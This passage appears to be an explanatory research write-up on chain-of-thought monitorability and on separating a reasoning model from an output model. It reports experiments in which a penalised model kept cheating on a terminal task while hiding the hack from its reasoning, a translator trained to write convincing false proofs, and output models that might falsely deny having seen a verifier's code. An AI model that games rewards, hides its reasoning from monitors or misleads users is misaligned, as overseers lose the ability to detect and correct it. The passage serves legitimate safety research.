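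The pair got 56.9% of test problems right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%). A single model trained for both aims got 22.3%. Some of that gap may be because the single model could not reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They did not study spillover, but it cannot occur during the second stage, because the solver is frozen and a penalty on the translator cannot change it.

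A frozen reasoning model can't learn from anything that happens after the output model starts training, which is a drawback for agents. In the terminal task, the output model issued the commands, so a reasoning model would have to learn from the results of another model's actions.

### Shah's caveats

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, welcomed lukemarks and colleagues' work but listed several reasons not to draw strong conclusions from it. The hack was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning, so the model could stop mentioning it in its chain of thought without doing worse at the task. The experiment used only one task, which allowed the model to learn narrow tricks. The researchers had set up the task so that only cheating earned the task reward, and had designed the penalty to cause obfuscation. They also removed the commands before the judge read the output, which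 was about as close as they could come to penalising the reasoning without looking at it.

Shah also did not find the results very alarming. Concealment came with an 11-point fall in the pass rate, which could mean that rewarding concealment makes models less competitive, or that the penalty really reduced bad behaviour.

The researchers accepted the caveats but replied that those runs had lasted only 10,000 episodes. In a run of 40,000, the model hid more and cheated more. The penalty the judge would have given the reasoning fell to 0.05, and the pass rate was 87%. This is only one run, but it counts against the more reassuring interpretation.

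Shah asked how hard the researchers had to work to produce obfuscation, since needing a long search for the right conditions would be good news for monitoring. They said the word penalties had worked on the first attempt. For the judge, they tried a few prompts until the output penalty behaved reasonably, and reported the first that seemed to work. A reader of the note also spent two hours checking the judge's code for bugs and found none, but did not check some sections.

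The size of the model may matter more. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter expected less spillover in models that distinguish more sharply between reasoning and answers, and suspected that Qwen3-4B hardly distinguished them. Korbak also expected spillover to shrink with size and with more training in reasoning. At the time, the researchers had tested only Qwen3-4B. If these expectations are right, frontier models need separate weights less than Qwen3-4B did. But spillover through the conditional route doesn't depend on a model confusing reasoning with answers, since it occurs even when two different models write them.

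Another commenter proposed a task that would require written reasoning. In this harder version of the detector puzzle, one device would respond to warm colours, another to soft objects and a third to round ones, and a final device would respond to certain combinations. A small model would probably have to write down the intermediate steps. If it stopped mentioning the devices and still got the answers right, it would have to be disguising its reasoning. The note doesn't show disguised reasoning, because its model could leave out the incriminating part.

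### The cost of a second model

Two models need more memory than one, and the output model has to process the whole chain of thought before it writes. The researchers estimate that this at most doubles the computation. In the terminal task, their paired runs took 30% longer than the single-model runs, with models of equal size and no optimisation.

A smaller output model would require less computation. If the chain of thought is 20,000 words long and the answer 500, and computation per word is proportional to model size, a second model of equal size would nearly double the total computation, while one a tenth of the size would add about 8%. A small model seems reasonable if it only has to phrase a conclusion tactfully, but it may do badly if it also has to write code or choose commands.

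Companies already use a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show users the raw reasoning, which may contain harmful content or confidential instructions. In OpenAI's own products, a separate model summarises the reasoning and blocks harmful material. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation also describes a separate model that writes the summaries users see and adds minimal delay.

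One commenter took this as a sign that companies might also be willing to let a second model write the answer. The engineering is similar, but a summariser gives none of the protection. The main model still writes the answer, so every penalty on the answer changes the weights that produce the reasoning.

### A misleading answer and an unread chain of thought

Separation preserves evidence of misbehaviour in the reasoning, but it does not make the answer honest. A separate output model trained with the penalty from the note's judge could still learn to claim that it couldn't see the verifier's code, even after reading reasoning that quoted it. A user who saw only the answer would be no safer than with a single model, and might be worse off because developers would have trained the output model specifically to write answers that raters like.

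Kim and Lee deliberately trained the translator to mislead their checker. They gave it the correct answer and rewarded it for a convincing proof of a wrong one. The checker learned from these proofs, and in the second round the translator needed more training to find false proofs that convinced the checker. In its honest role, the translator gave the solver's final answer on 99.8% of test problems. This suggests that it reported the solver's answers faithfully, but its explanations could still have given different reasons from the solver's.

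The benefit of the split therefore depends on how much of the reasoning somebody reads. If nobody reads any, the split adds expense without improving safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor reads 1% of conversations and catches 90% of the misbehaviour in them when the reasoning is open about it, but only 5% when it isn't. Either way, more than 99% of incidents go unnoticed. But after 1,000 incidents, the developers have almost certainly caught at least one if the reasoning is open, compared with a 39% chance if it isn't. Reading a small sample can therefore reveal a common problem in time to fix it in the next model. It does very little to protect people who receive misleading answers from the current model, and it may come too late if a single incident does serious harm.

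Users could help read the chain of thought, and Kokotajlo wants companies to show it to them, with a few exceptions. One commenter on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* had used OpenAI's o3-mini, which hid its reasoning and kept failing at part of a task. The commenter found out why only by reading Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on the same task. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes no recommendation on whether to show users the reasoning, because visible reasoning could embarrass a company and tempt it to train the reasoning to look safe. A separate output model reduces some of that pressure by giving users a presentable text, but only if the company doesn't start penalising the reasoning model as well.

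Developers could also have a monitor compare each answer with the reasoning behind it and penalise the output model for contradictions. They would have to withhold this penalty from the reasoning model too, or that model could learn to avoid contradictions by leaving out facts that the output model would deny.
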